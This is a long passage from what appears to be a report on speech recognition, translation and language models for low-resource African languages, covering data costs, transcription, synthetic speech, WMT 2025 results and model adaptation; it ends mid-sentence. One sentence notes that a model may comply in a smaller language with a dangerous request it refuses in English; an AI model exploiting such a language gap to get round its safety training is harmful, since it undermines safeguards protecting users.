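The best public figure for the price of those hours comes from *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues, 2025). The figure is based on NaijaVoices, a collection of Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá speech whose creators put its true cost at more than $600,000. A third of that, divided by 579 usable hours of Hausa, is about $345 an hour. At that rate, the extra 4,450 hours would cost about $1.5 million. CLEAR Global and its partners estimate at least $100 to $150 an hour in the best case, which would bring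 the total to between $445,000 and $670,000. The $345 figure assumes an equal split among the three languages, which is a guess, and presumably includes some spending that a larger project would not have to repeat.

The number of hours is even less certain than the price. For Kinyarwanda, the rule works well up to about 50 hours and then overestimates the gains. Doubling Whisper's data from 50 to 100 hours cut the WER by 13%, the next doubling cut it by 10%, and going from 500 to 1,000 hours cut it by 7%. From a WER of 12.5% at 50 hours, the rule predicts 4.5% at 1,400 hours, but the measured figure was 7.1%. The rule fits Hausa even less well. In DeRenzi and colleagues' tests, doubling the human recordings from 250 to 500 hours cut the WER by only 2% to 6%, depending on the test set.

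One reason may be that some errors have nothing to do with training data. DeRenzi and colleagues asked native speakers to check words their models always got "wrong". All 20 Hausa cases and all 19 Dholuo cases turned out to be acceptable. In Dholuo, for example, people write the word for "hour" as either *sa* or *saa*. The team picked frequent words, so this doesn't show what share of all errors are actually acceptable words, but no amount of extra speech would remove errors of this kind.

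If each doubling of the training data cut the word error rate (WER) by 13% instead of 19.2%, going from 40% to 10% would take about ten doublings, or some 50,000 hours of speech. That is more than anyone is likely to pay for. Whisper got below 10% in Kinyarwanda with 200 hours because it was already at 12.5% after 50. If a recogniser is still at 40% after 50 hours, the problem is probably its transcripts, its recordings or the choice of model, and an agency should check these before it buys more speech.

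### Thirty hours of work for one hour of speech

Transcribing speech takes much longer than recording it. Diarra and colleagues measured how long ten native speakers took to transcribe Bambara by correcting a speech recogniser's rough draft, which was cut into segments averaging 2.2 seconds. Three of them, observed in an office, needed about 30 hours of work for each hour of speech. At home, with power cuts and poor internet connections, the whole team needed about 36 hours, assuming that everyone worked an eight-hour day. Professional transcribers of English typically take three to six hours, starting without a draft.

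All nine transcribers who answered a survey had been to university, but six had studied written Bambara for less than three years. They had to write sounds in a spelling system they didn't use in daily life and decide how to spell dialect forms. Transcription should take less time than it did for Bambara in languages with more writers, and more time in those with almost none.

At 30 hours of work per hour of speech, a modest 200-hour set takes 6,000 hours, or about three years for one full-time person. The 4,500 hours of speech in the earlier example would take almost 70 years. Some collectors therefore transcribe only part of what they record. *WAXAL* (2026), a large African speech collection, provides transcriptions for about 10–17% of its speech recognition recordings and releases the rest for pretraining.

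### How projects collect speech

CLEAR Global set up its own platform, TWB Voice, in 2025. According to the platform's guide, also titled *TWB Voice*, CLEAR Global's volunteers can record clips, rate other people's recordings and transcribe them. A pilot in north-eastern Nigeria aimed for 50–100 hours per language and collected about 68 hours of Hausa, 62 of Kanuri and 15 of Shuwa Arabic. Judging by the Kinyarwanda results, there is enough Hausa and Kanuri for a useful start if the recordings are clean, but not enough Shuwa Arabic.

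Contributors usually read a short written prompt aloud in a quiet place, though some projects ask them to speak freely. A second person then listens to the recording. Under CLEAR Global's *Guidelines for validation*, this person rejects a clip if words are missing, several people are talking or the background is loud, and can report clips that are offensive or in the wrong language.

African Next Voices works on a much larger scale, with separate teams in several countries. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) describes the Kenyan collection, about 3,000 hours of speech from 4,677 people in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. About three-quarters is spontaneous speech, for which contributors chose a question or a picture in a phone app and talked about it for up to 90 seconds. The largest share of prompts was about farming and food. In the remaining quarter or so,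 people read sentences aloud. Reviewers rejected 1.5–5% of the read clips and 6–17% of the spontaneous ones, mostly for poor sound or background noise.

The Kenyan transcribers wrote down exactly what people said, following set rules for numbers, accents and punctuation. They tagged words from other languages, marked pauses longer than two seconds, and rejected any recording with more than two unclear passages. Checkers reviewed the transcripts and verified 10% of them twice to provide a reliable test set. The unexplained tags that CLEAR Global's partners found in their Kikuyu data look the same, so that data may well have come from this collection. A developer who leaves the tags in trains the recogniser to write them.

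People who join TWB Voice accept the platform's general terms, then a separate consent form on how others will use their voice. CLEAR Global's *Informed consent* gives contributors the right to have their recordings deleted and to ask who has downloaded them, but copies of open data that others have already downloaded are hard to recall. In Kenya, contributors had to consent before creating a profile, and the team kept their phone and identity numbers apart from the recordings. Many were still reluctant to share those numbers, and the team had more success when it worked through local people whom the community already trusted. *Swivuriso* (2025), the South African dataset, also omits personal details and includes safeguards against voice cloning.

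The Kenyan project paid speakers about $16 for each hour of accepted recordings and transcribers about $38 an hour. Wanzare and colleagues don't specify whether transcribers were paid per hour of audio or per hour of work. If it was per hour of audio, and Kenyan transcribers were as slow as those in Mali, they would have earned about $1.30 for each hour worked. Either way, pay for speaking and transcribing seems to be a small part of the $345 estimate. The rest has to cover reviewers, travel, venues, software, staff and rejected clips.

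Other projects pay differently. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a Nigerian speech-translation dataset, paid each speaker $15 for about 250 sentences. *AfriSwitch* (2026), a test of mixed-language speech, paid transcribers $10 to $50 an hour. *WaxalNet* (2026), a test of spontaneous speech in 19 languages, did not pay the native speakers who checked its transcripts, though the most active could become co-authors. CLEAR Global's *Recognition* describes a points system for TWB Voice, with certificates, payments above certain thresholds and mobile data for people who record a lot.

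Money alone doesn't produce a representative set of voices. The Kenyan team aimed for equal numbers of men and women and at least 15% of contributors from each age group. Men made up 48% of contributors and women 41%, and the gender of the rest wasn't recorded. Only 5% gave an age over 40, although about 40% gave no age. About 64% had education beyond secondary school, and under 3% had only been to primary school. The app also failed on some older, cheaper phones. So the people most likely to need a voice service, such as older farmers who never learned to read, are probably the least represented in the recordings.

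### Synthetic speech

Developers could make their own recordings if a program could speak the language. DeRenzi and colleagues used a language model such as GPT-4o or Claude to write several hundred thousand short sentences in the language, then used a text-to-speech program, which turns writing into a voice, to read them aloud. They fine-tuned W2v-BERT on human and synthetic speech together. They made more than 2,500 hours of synthetic speech in Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa at under 1% of the estimated cost of human recordings. Both figures exclude fixed costs, such as building a collection platform or a text-to-speech program.

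The first step already fails for some languages. Native speakers rated model-written sentences in ten languages for naturalness, on a scale from one to seven. At least one model scored above five in eight of the languages, but every model scored below four in Kanuri and in Kinande, a language of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GPT-4o wrote good Hausa when asked for Kanuri. Three of the ten people who rated the Kanuri sentences still gave GPT-4o their highest marks, so human ratings also need to be checked. The team used models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may write better Kanuri.

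Another problem was that every synthetic voice was male, because the team had trained the text-to-speech programs on Bible recordings by men. In Hausa, this did not make the recogniser worse for women. For the other two languages, the test recordings didn't allow a comparison.

For Hausa, a recogniser trained on 250 hours of human speech and 250 hours of synthetic speech did about as well as one trained on 500 hours of human speech. But training on the 250 human hours alone worked nearly as well, with a word error rate only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points higher than with 500. More speech of either kind therefore helped Hausa little at that stage, so the experiment is weak evidence that synthetic speech can replace human speech, and so halve the recording budget, where more data would still make a big difference.

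Dholuo and Chichewa are a better test, because the team had only 19 and 34 hours of human speech.

| Language and test set | Human speech only | With synthetic speech added |
|---|---|---|
| Dholuo, Common Voice | 30.7% | 28.8% (19 hours) |
| Dholuo, FLEURS | 26.9% | 27.2% (19 hours) |
| Chichewa, Zambezi Voice | 19.8% | 18.5% (68 hours) |
| Chichewa, FLEURS | 35.4% | 33.4% (68 hours) |

Where synthetic speech helped, it cut the WER by about 6% of its original value. Dholuo improved on only one of its two test sets, and larger amounts of synthetic speech brought no further gain there. For Chichewa, using four hours of synthetic speech for every hour of human speech gave a worse result on Zambezi Voice than using no synthetic speech. CLEAR Global concludes that these recognisers are still too weak for practical use, and that the benefits are smallest in the languages that need them most. Synthetic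 speech is cheap enough to be worth trying once an agency has some human recordings, but agencies will still need to collect those recordings.

### SimbaBench: 46 African languages compared

The results so far come from a handful of languages. For *Voice of a Continent* (2025), Elmadany, Kwon and colleagues gathered all the public African speech data they could find, 8,605 hours in 61 languages, and used it to build a test called SimbaBench. As with text and models, the number of speakers was a poor guide to the amount of data. Oromo, with 45 million speakers, had 34 hours, while South Ndebele, with 2.4 million, had 223. Nigerian Pidgin, which they estimate has about 120 million speakers, had 13 minutes.

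For speech recognition, SimbaBench has 56 test sets in 46 languages. Among existing models tested without fine-tuning, MMS had an average word error rate of 75.9%, and one version of Whisper, which officially covers few African languages, had a rate of 612% because it added so many words. After fine-tuning on five hours of speech per language, the best of five models, based on Meta's SeamlessM4T, averaged 41.7%, but error rates still exceeded 100% for Susu, Tigrinya and two other languages.

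An average of 41.7% would be useless for most services, but it reflects how little training data each language had. Scores can be far better for languages with plenty of data, such as Kinyarwanda and Swahili. The comparison covers only open models and predates Keren and colleagues' Omnilingual ASR. SimbaBench is most useful for seeing which languages are furthest behind and how much scores can vary with the recordings.

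### Phone calls, dialects and mixed languages

Two of the Zulu test sets in SimbaBench show how much the type of recording matters. One contains people reading aloud into good microphones, and the other contains telephone speech.

| Model | Zulu, good microphones | Zulu, telephone |
|---|---|---|
| MMS, not fine-tuned | 31.3% | 70.1% |
| SeamlessM4T, fine-tuned | 23.9% | 108.5% |
| MMS, fine-tuned | 26.4% | 38.6% |
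| Whisper, fine-tuned | 33.9% | 27.6% |

The fine-tuned model that was best on good microphones was the worst of the five on the telephone. Whisper was the only model in the table that did better on phone speech. Traditional phone lines carry only the lower part of the sound range, which removes much of the difference between an *s* and an *f*. Akera and colleagues prepared their Whisper models for this by reducing 5% of the training clips to phone quality, and by adding noise and changing the speed of the speech. They did not report a separate test on real calls, so it isn't clear how much this helped.

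Clean recordings can be a problem. The Kenyan app rejected recordings if the room was too noisy, which makes transcription easier but leaves out the sound of a market or a crowded clinic. CLEAR Global's *Read voice data versus spontaneous voice data* recommends starting a new language with read speech and adding spontaneous speech to make the tool more robust.

Dialects divide a language's data further. All the Somali speech in the Kenyan collection is in Maxatiri, the northern dialect that serves as the written standard, and 97% of the Maasai speech is in one of two varieties. Wanzare and colleagues deliberately favoured the dialects of radio and other formal media because more people understand them. That is reasonable with a limited budget, but a caller who easily follows the Somali news may speak another dialect and get poor results from a recogniser trained on Maxatiri.

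Accents raise the same problem in larger languages, including the English that many aid workers use. Elmadany and colleagues included 200 hours of African-accented English, covering 120 accents from 13 countries, but that is less than two hours per accent on average.

Many speakers also switch languages within a sentence. This is normal in much of Africa, but such speech makes up only about 34 hours, or 0.4%, of SimbaBench. A recogniser trained on one language has to fit the foreign word into that language's spelling, and people disagree on how to write it. In a Chichewa test sentence from DeRenzi and colleagues, the reference transcript had the English word "millisecond", the model wrote "milceand", and the native speaker who checked both wanted the Chichewa form *milisekondi*. *AfriSwitch* should represent mixed-language speech better, since its recordings come from YouTube videos and podcasts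 in 16 languages and varieties. But its transcribers were all college-educated and aged 18 to 35, and might write informal speech differently from other people.

An agency planning a hotline could learn more from its own calls than from any of these scores. Transcribing three hours of calls, recorded with the callers' consent, would take about 90 hours at the Bambara rate. Three hours of calls is enough to compare several recognisers on the phones, dialects and mixtures of languages that its callers use.

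## Machine translation and chat models

Once a speech recogniser has transcribed a caller's question, other software must interpret it and reply in the caller's language. Translation and conversation used to need separate programs, but general language models now do both. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that most of the 36 teams in WMT 2025, a long-running annual translation contest, used such models.

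### How skills carry over from large languages

A multilingual model uses the same weights for all its languages. Pretraining adjusts these weights to predict the next token in English, Hindi and Swahili alike, which tends to give words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. If Swahili *maji* and English "water" have similar numbers, the model can use what it learned about water from English text, such as its link with cholera, when it processes Swahili. It can then answer a Swahili question about cholera even if nearly all the medical text in its corpus was in English.

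Training on a large language helps a model most with languages that resemble it. Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, has little digital text, but it shares its script and much of its vocabulary with Hindi. The model also needs enough text in the smaller language itself to link its words to the right meanings. If a Kanuri word occurs ten times among trillions of tokens, training barely adjusts the weights for it.

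The languages in a multilingual model also share a limited number of weights. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) describes multilingual models from 2019 to 2022 that covered more than a hundred languages but did badly in the smaller ones unless developers trained them further on each language.

### Short tokens make answers slow and expensive

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, and a model takes about the same time to write each token. Text therefore costs more and takes longer to write in languages that the tokeniser cuts into small pieces.

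"Please do not drink the water from the old well" has ten common words, so a typical tokeniser should need about ten tokens. If the Fulani translation has the same 38 letters and nine spaces, a tokeniser built with little Fulani text might cut the Latin-alphabet version into two-letter pieces, making 19 tokens. Models have to write the Adlam alphabet byte by byte, and each letter takes four bytes, so the Adlam version needs 38 × 4 + 9 = 161 tokens. The table uses a price of $10 per million tokens and a speed of 50 tokens a second.

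| | English | Fulani, Latin letters | Fulani, Adlam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 10 | 19 | 161 |
| Cost of a million such sentences | $100 | $190 | $1,610 |
| Time to write one sentence | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The ratios stay the same whatever the provider charges. A reply of ten such sentences would take 2 seconds in English and 32 seconds in Adlam, which is too long for a caller to wait.

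More tokens also give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each token had a 99% chance of being right, the whole sentence would be right 90% of the time with ten tokens and 83% with 19. The real difference is probably smaller, because the first piece of a word often makes the rest easy to predict.

### Translation scores from WMT 2025

WMT's organisers compared 60 systems, made up of 36 entries and 24 language models and online services whose translations they collected. They used recent texts, such as news from February 2025, and picked difficult ones where they had enough to choose from. For most of the 16 language pairs that people judged, professional translators marked each error as minor or major. The translators then scored each passage, usually about 100 words long, from 0 to 100. They also scored a professional's translation, without being told which one it was.

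The table shows seven of the languages the systems translated English into. Agreement is the correlation between different judges' scores for the same passages, where 1 would be perfect.

| Language | Best system | Its score | Human translator | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.9 | 92.6 | 0.85 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2 | 88.7 | 0.57 |
| Ukrainian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 87.3 | 0.64 |
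| Estonian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 | 83.1 | 0.53 |
| Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 | 0.69 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 0.96 |
| Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 9.6 | 0.17 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 pairs and at least matched the human translator in ten of those. Its result for Bhojpuri is the most striking, since Joshi and colleagues had put the language in their second-lowest class only five years earlier. A translation that beats the human one is not necessarily perfect, because, as Kocmi and colleagues point out, the human versions did not go through the checks that a sworn or published translation would.

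The Maasai test failed, so the similar scores for machine and human translation are not evidence that the two are equally good. Judges gave almost everything a very low score, including the professional translation, which got 9.6 out of 100, and they hardly agreed with one another. The human translations may have been poor, or the judges may have used a different dialect or spelling. Kocmi and colleagues call the machine translations largely unusable, which may be true, but these scores cannot establish it.

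Smaller models fall much further behind larger ones in small languages. The 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, which anyone can download, scored 88.6 from Czech into Ukrainian, against 92.9 for Gemini. From English into Estonian it scored 45.9 against 78.8, and into Bhojpuri 56.0 against 94.9. An agency that used Gemma to keep its data on its own computers would lose little quality in Ukrainian but a great deal in Bhojpuri.

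Translation is also worse when the source text comes from a speech recogniser. The best scores for Estonian were 96.8 on fiction and 71.0 on automatic transcripts of online videos. Part of that gap may reflect the choice of texts, because the organisers picked difficult videos but had too little fiction to do the same. A voice hotline would have the same problem, and its transcripts would be worse if the callers speak a low-resource language.

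### Answers in the wrong language

Models sometimes reply in a different language from the one requested. In WMT 2025, systems asked for Maasai often wrote Swahili, and those asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic. CLEAR Global also saw models write Hausa when asked for Kanuri.

Egyptian and Standard Arabic are closely related, so confusing them resembles the way language identifiers confuse Kinyarwanda and Kirundi. But Maasai and Swahili belong to different language families, as do Kanuri and Hausa. The languages in each pair are spoken in the same region. Text that mentions Kanuri speakers or the towns of north-eastern Nigeria is much more likely to be in Hausa or English than in Kanuri, so the model probably learns to associate the name "Kanuri" with Hausa words.

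Automatic scores can miss that a translation is in the wrong variety of a language. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which was trained partly on automatic quality scores, came first in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues explain that automatic measures usually have no information about which language the user asked for, so a good translation into Standard Arabic would pass.

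Systems can also write in the wrong script. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and three systems asked for Cyrillic wrote more than 95% of their words in Latin letters. Judges scored such passages inconsistently, from 10 to 90. As with OCR, a simple program can catch the wrong script, but catching Hausa in place of Kanuri requires a speaker or a language identifier trained on both.

### Two benchmarks for African languages

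Sahara, a test that Adebara and colleagues built from public datasets, has texts from 50 of Africa's 54 countries in five scripts (Arabic, Coptic, Ethiopic, Latin and Vai). Developers can submit new models to its online leaderboard. But 472 of Sahara's 517 languages have only language-identification data, so for those languages it tests only whether a model can recognise the language, not whether it can answer a question in it. CLEAR Global, which commissioned the work, cites it as evidence that tools for African languages still lag behind those for English, French and Mandarin.

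*AfroBench* (2023) covers fewer languages, 64, but tests them on 15 tasks using 22 datasets. It found large gaps between African languages and English on most tasks, and performance varied with how much text was available in each language. According to Marivate, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 59% in the 2025 version, the best result among commercial models. The 64 languages have relatively large amounts of text, so the average across all African languages would presumably be lower. Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would probably score higher.

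### Reading, reasoning, writing and local knowledge

An average score such as 59% depends on several abilities. A model may misunderstand the question, lack the relevant knowledge, reason badly or write a poor answer, and each problem needs a different remedy.

Lim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?*, ran an experiment that helps to separate the first two. They gave school maths problems to three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, and asked for the working and the answer in the language of the problem. They then translated the problems into English with Google Translate, gave the models the translations and still asked for the answer in the original language.

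| Model | Chinese problem | Swahili problem | Swahili problem translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 79.9% | 16.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 88.8% | 45.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 88.3% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

For the smallest model, translating the problem closed 47 points of the 64-point gap between Swahili and Chinese. The model still had to write its working in Swahili, so most of the loss came from reading the Swahili. For the largest model, translation closed almost the whole gap. Thai, which has much more text online than Swahili, had no such gap, and the smallest model scored 80.2% in it.

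Translation helped less on harder maths problems. The smallest model scored 56.4% in Chinese, 14.2% in Swahili and 24.4% when the Swahili problems were translated. Harder problems need longer working, so writing each step in Swahili probably became the main obstacle. In another version of the test, the model first received a short English outline of how the problem was built. Swahili scores often rose, but few of the gains for individual languages were statistically significant.

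The scores exclude answers that were not in the requested language, which may make the results look better than they are. The models also date from 2024. Still, the experiment suggests that, for languages with good machine translation, it is practical to translate the question into English before the model works on it. For Kanuri, the translation would be the weakest step.

Marivate cites a 2022 test in ten or so Indigenous languages of the Americas, in which models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Without further training, they did little better than guessing in most of the languages. A 2024 test of text generation in 29 Indian languages found consistent gaps in quality. Safety training is also uneven, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a smaller language.

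Systems that translate general text well can still struggle with specialist vocabulary. One WMT 2025 test of Icelandic contained 971 uses of terms from football, chess and other games, which the systems had considerable trouble translating. In a test of Icelandic legal terms, the best system was an online translation service that the organisers had not selected for human judging, and Gemini came third. A system chosen for its overall score may therefore be the wrong one for texts on vaccination or land law.

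Local knowledge is even harder to test. CLEAR Global supported a contest in which developers predicted how Kenyan clinicians would respond to medical scenarios. Out of more than 8,000 submissions, the best scored 0.442 on a measure of word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. A sensible answer worded differently from the clinician's can score as low as a dangerous one, so the score is weak evidence of medical safety. For farming advice, CLEAR Global and the company Gooey have built test sets in 12 languages, including Hausa, Kikuyu, Fulani and Pashto.

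### A grammar book in the prompt

A user can put material about a new language in the prompt instead of training a model on that language. The idea became popular after a test on Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with almost no text online. Given a grammar of Kalamang, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1 out of 100 on chrF when translating into the language, and a linguist working from the same kind of material scored 57.0.

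Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, tested this approach on Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers around Lake Chad. The work was part of SynMT, a project run by XRI Global for CLEAR Global. The team scanned a 373-page grammar and corrected the text by hand, which also made it unlikely that the model had already been trained on it. One set of prompts to GPT-4.1 contained a dictionary and the whole grammar, more than 300,000 tokens. The other contained the dictionary and only the grammar's 2,001 translated example sentences. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, each prompt with the whole grammar would cost at least 60 cents before any discount for repeated text.

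The team tested general sentences and sentences built around humanitarian terms from CLEAR Global's glossary. Three native speakers wrote the reference translations. To measure fluency, they compared a machine translation with a human one without seeing the English. To measure accuracy, they translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer in meaning to the original. A linguist with no real knowledge of Kanuri also translated the general sentences, using the grammar and dictionary.

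| Sentences | Translator and material | chrF | Preferred for accuracy | Preferred for fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian | GPT-4.1, whole grammar | 23.4 | 17.6% | 3.4% |
| Humanitarian | GPT-4.1, example sentences | 24.3 | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| General | GPT-4.1, whole grammar | 17.7 | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| General | GPT-4.1, example sentences | 19.2 | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| General | Linguist, whole grammar | 19.3 | 13.5% | 5.8% |

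If judges could not tell the machine and human translations apart, each preference figure would be 50%. Shaw and colleagues doubled their figures so that 100% meant parity, and the table halves them to restore the original scale. CLEAR Global's summary gives the doubled figure for humanitarian accuracy, 35%, but compares it with a target of 50%, which makes the translations look twice as close to human quality as they were. Judges preferred the machine translation for accuracy in about 18 of every 100 humanitarian sentences, and for fluency in about four.

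A machine translation that loses the comparison may still convey the message. In one case the judge preferred the machine's version of a sentence about teaching mothers to feed young children. But some translations lost the message completely, such as advice to keep away from a person shouting in public, which came back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed." Some meaning also gets lost in the back-translation or the human translation. When native speakers translated one sentence both ways, a toad became a salamander.

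The example sentences helped more than the whole grammar, though the two tied on humanitarian accuracy. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The whole grammar already contained these sentences, so its hundreds of pages of explanation added nothing measurable. Shaw and colleagues also cite a study of 16 languages in which an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, did better without the full grammar in all but three cases. The linguist did no better than the model, which suggests that the grammar lacked what a translator needs, not just that the model used it badly.

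CLEAR Global concludes that chrF scores below 25 are a poor guide to human judgement. In its Kanuri results, for example, humanitarian sentences scored about five points higher than general ones, but judges found them more accurate and less fluent. Scores also depend on the kind of sentence tested. When the prompt included the example sentences, GPT-4.1 scored 32.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri textbook, so a developer who tested only on those would have overestimated how well it translates Kanuri.

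Other teams now choose the examples separately for each sentence. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) describes an entry to a WMT contest on languages such as Khasi, Bodo and Karbi. A search program finds translated sentences that share words with the sentence to be translated, giving more weight to rare words, and puts them in a prompt for Gemini. Fine-tuned translation models dominated that contest in earlier years.

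### How far the gap has closed

By mid-2025, the best model had caught up with professional translators in Bhojpuri, Serbian and Ukrainian, and had nearly caught up in Egyptian Arabic. It was still behind in Estonian and Icelandic, and very far behind in Kanuri. There is no usable measurement for Maasai.

Developers have since released several generations of stronger models, which probably translate better, but published tests in small languages lag behind. Kwon and colleagues' 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.7 covered only language identification, and Lim and colleagues' reasoning tests, published in October 2026, used models from 2024. Progress is easier to see in large languages. *North Small Translate*, a September 2026 paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, reports that the 2024 WMT test is now nearly solved for these languages.

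The 2026 contest will not fill all these gaps. The WMT (2026) task description lists 23 language pairs. It adds Northern Sámi, Ligurian, Ladin and Kazakh but drops Bhojpuri and Maasai, leaving no language of sub-Saharan Africa. The organisers also planned to include fewer closed commercial models, which include many of the strongest. Language institutes for Ligurian, Ladin, Estonian and Icelandic are among the contest's partners. CLEAR Global supported data and judging for the 2025 contest through a grant that ended in March 2026, but there is no evidence that this is why the African languages were dropped.

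### Too few people to judge

It is hard to find judges for a language without institutes or grants. Shaw and colleagues needed 400 fluency judgements and 400 back-translations for their 200 humanitarian translations alone. The same three people provided all of these, and had also written the reference translations. With so few judges, individual habits affect the results. CLEAR Global found that ratings of model-written sentences sometimes depended more on the rater than on the model.

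One cheaper option is to translate an existing English test, but its questions are still about things that English speakers write about, and translation mistakes lower the model's score. Marivate cites a 2024 project that had to correct FLORES, a widely used set of translated sentences, in four African languages. Automatic measures are not an easy substitute. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) relied on chrF++ alone for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody knew whether newer measures worked in those languages.

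Tests can also leak into training data. If a crawler collects a page that contains test sentences and their translations, a model trained on that page may reproduce the answers from memory. Suppose a model can translate 50% of sentences well, but a fifth of the test sentences have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score will be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. Low-resource languages are especially at risk, because developers reuse the same few tests and have little other text to train on. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) acknowledges that this risk can't be ruled out even for FLORES+, a later version of FLORES. CLEAR Global recommends keeping part of each test secret.

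Marivate argues that these difficulties have a common cause, the "annotation scarcity paradox". Models can now produce text in hundreds of languages, but judging whether that text is fluent, true and culturally appropriate takes people with deep knowledge of the language. Such people are few, and projects often underpay them or don't pay them at all. As a result, reported progress exceeds what anyone can confirm. By Marivate's count, a major benchmark covers 64 of Africa's 2,144 languages, and benchmarks for the Americas cover fewer than 25 of more than 1,000 Indigenous languages.

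An obvious reply is to let a strong model do the judging. Marivate objects that the judge would have the same gaps as the model it assesses, and the case of Shy-hunyuan-MT supports this. A better reply is to use the available judges more efficiently. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the chance that a model of ability θ passes a test item as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

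where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Take two models with abilities 0 and 1. On an item with *b* = 0.5 and *a* = 2, their chances are 27% and 73%, so the item helps to tell them apart. On a very easy item with *b* = −4, both pass more than 99.9% of the time, and a judge's work on it is wasted. But developers need a fair number of judgements to estimate *a* and *b* in the first place, and the smallest languages don't have them.

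The WMT results also complicate the argument, because more judges did not bring more agreement. Agreement was 0.23 among the 39 judges for Chinese and 0.28 among the 40 for Japanese, but 0.85 among the four for Bhojpuri. Clear instructions and a shared standard of the language may matter as much as the number of judges. CLEAR Global also still considers the lack of training data one of the main bottlenecks, alongside evaluation.

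Marivate acknowledges that the paper reviews only selected work, draws mostly on African languages, and comes from someone active in the field it criticises. It gives strong evidence that judges are scarce, but less support for the claim that the shortage is structural and that better technical methods alone cannot solve it.

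## Adding a missing language to a model

If no model handles a language well enough, developers can train an existing one further, build a new one, or translate between the user and a model that works in English. The choice depends mainly on how much text exists in the language. *BYOL*, the Microsoft paper that sorts languages by words of web text, recommends translation below 5 million words and continued pretraining between 5 million and 2 billion. Above 2 billion, fine-tuning for particular tasks is usually enough. The boundaries are rough, and a language that resembles a well-supported one may need less text.

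### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the cheapest kind of training. It suits a model that can already read the language but answers badly or lacks the right vocabulary. The training examples could be farmers' questions paired with good answers. With LoRA, the method used for Sinhala OCR, one graphics card is often enough.

*Pula* (Brown and Marivate, 2024) added Setswana to models of 1 to 14 billion weights. The two largest translated between English and Setswana better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading commercial models at the time.

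A few thousand examples can't teach a model a language, and they can make the model worse. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a version of NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, on some 52,000 sentence pairs from old books in 20 languages. NLLB already covered nine of these, and its average chrF++ score for translating into those nine fell from 36.7 to 21.2. They attribute the drop to the small amount of data. The books' old spellings probably also lowered the scores, because the test sentences used modern ones.

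### Continued pretraining and new tokens

Continued pretraining on raw text in the new language adjusts the same weights that store the model's English, so a model trained only on the new text gradually gets worse at everything else. The usual remedy for this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is to keep some English in the training text. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) adapted Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, by training it on 10 billion more tokens. In two versions, 40% of the text was English, taken from educational web pages in one and mathematics in the other, according to Princeton's *Lugha-Llama* post.

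Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted five open models to 20 African languages with about 26 billion tokens. They note that such training often does little to improve skills such as mathematical reasoning, partly because the text available in low-resource languages covers few subjects. One remedy is to add material on the missing subjects. *AfriqueLlama 8B*, a web page for the Llama version, lists 22.8 billion tokens of African-language text plus about a billion each of computer code and mathematics. It claims a gain of 14.1 points, or 39.9%, over the original model, which implies a rise from about 35 to 49.

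Developers can also add common strings from the new language to the model's vocabulary as new tokens before training. They give each new token a starting list of numbers, often the average of the lists for the pieces it replaces. *Qwen2.5-MM-1.5B-Base* (2025), a small model adapted for Burmese, has more than 500 added tokens. Its developer claims that these cut the token count of Burmese text by 75–85% and make training four times faster. This is plausible because each Burmese character takes three bytes and one new token can cover a whole syllable.

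The saving is smaller in languages that use Latin letters. In the *BYOL* data, the same instructions took 187 million tokens in English and 250 million in Chichewa, so matching the English count would save about a quarter. The model also needs plenty of text to learn useful numbers for new tokens. A language with very little text may do better with the existing tokens, which the model has already trained on.

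### A full pipeline for Chichewa and Māori

*BYOL* combines most of these steps and applies them to Chichewa and Māori, two low-resource languages from unrelated families. The need is clear for Chichewa, since fewer than 4% of Malawians speak English.

The researchers first had to pick a model to adapt. They used GPT-4.1 to write 1,250 English sentences on 25 subjects, had each candidate translate them into Chichewa and back, and compared the results with the originals. Google's Gemma 3 scored 34.2 on chrF++, against 20.0 for Qwen3 and 15.9 for Llama 3.1. This test is cheap to repeat because it needs no Chichewa test data. But a model that left every sentence in English would get a perfect score, so a Chichewa speaker should also check the translations.

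The pretraining corpus had three equal parts:

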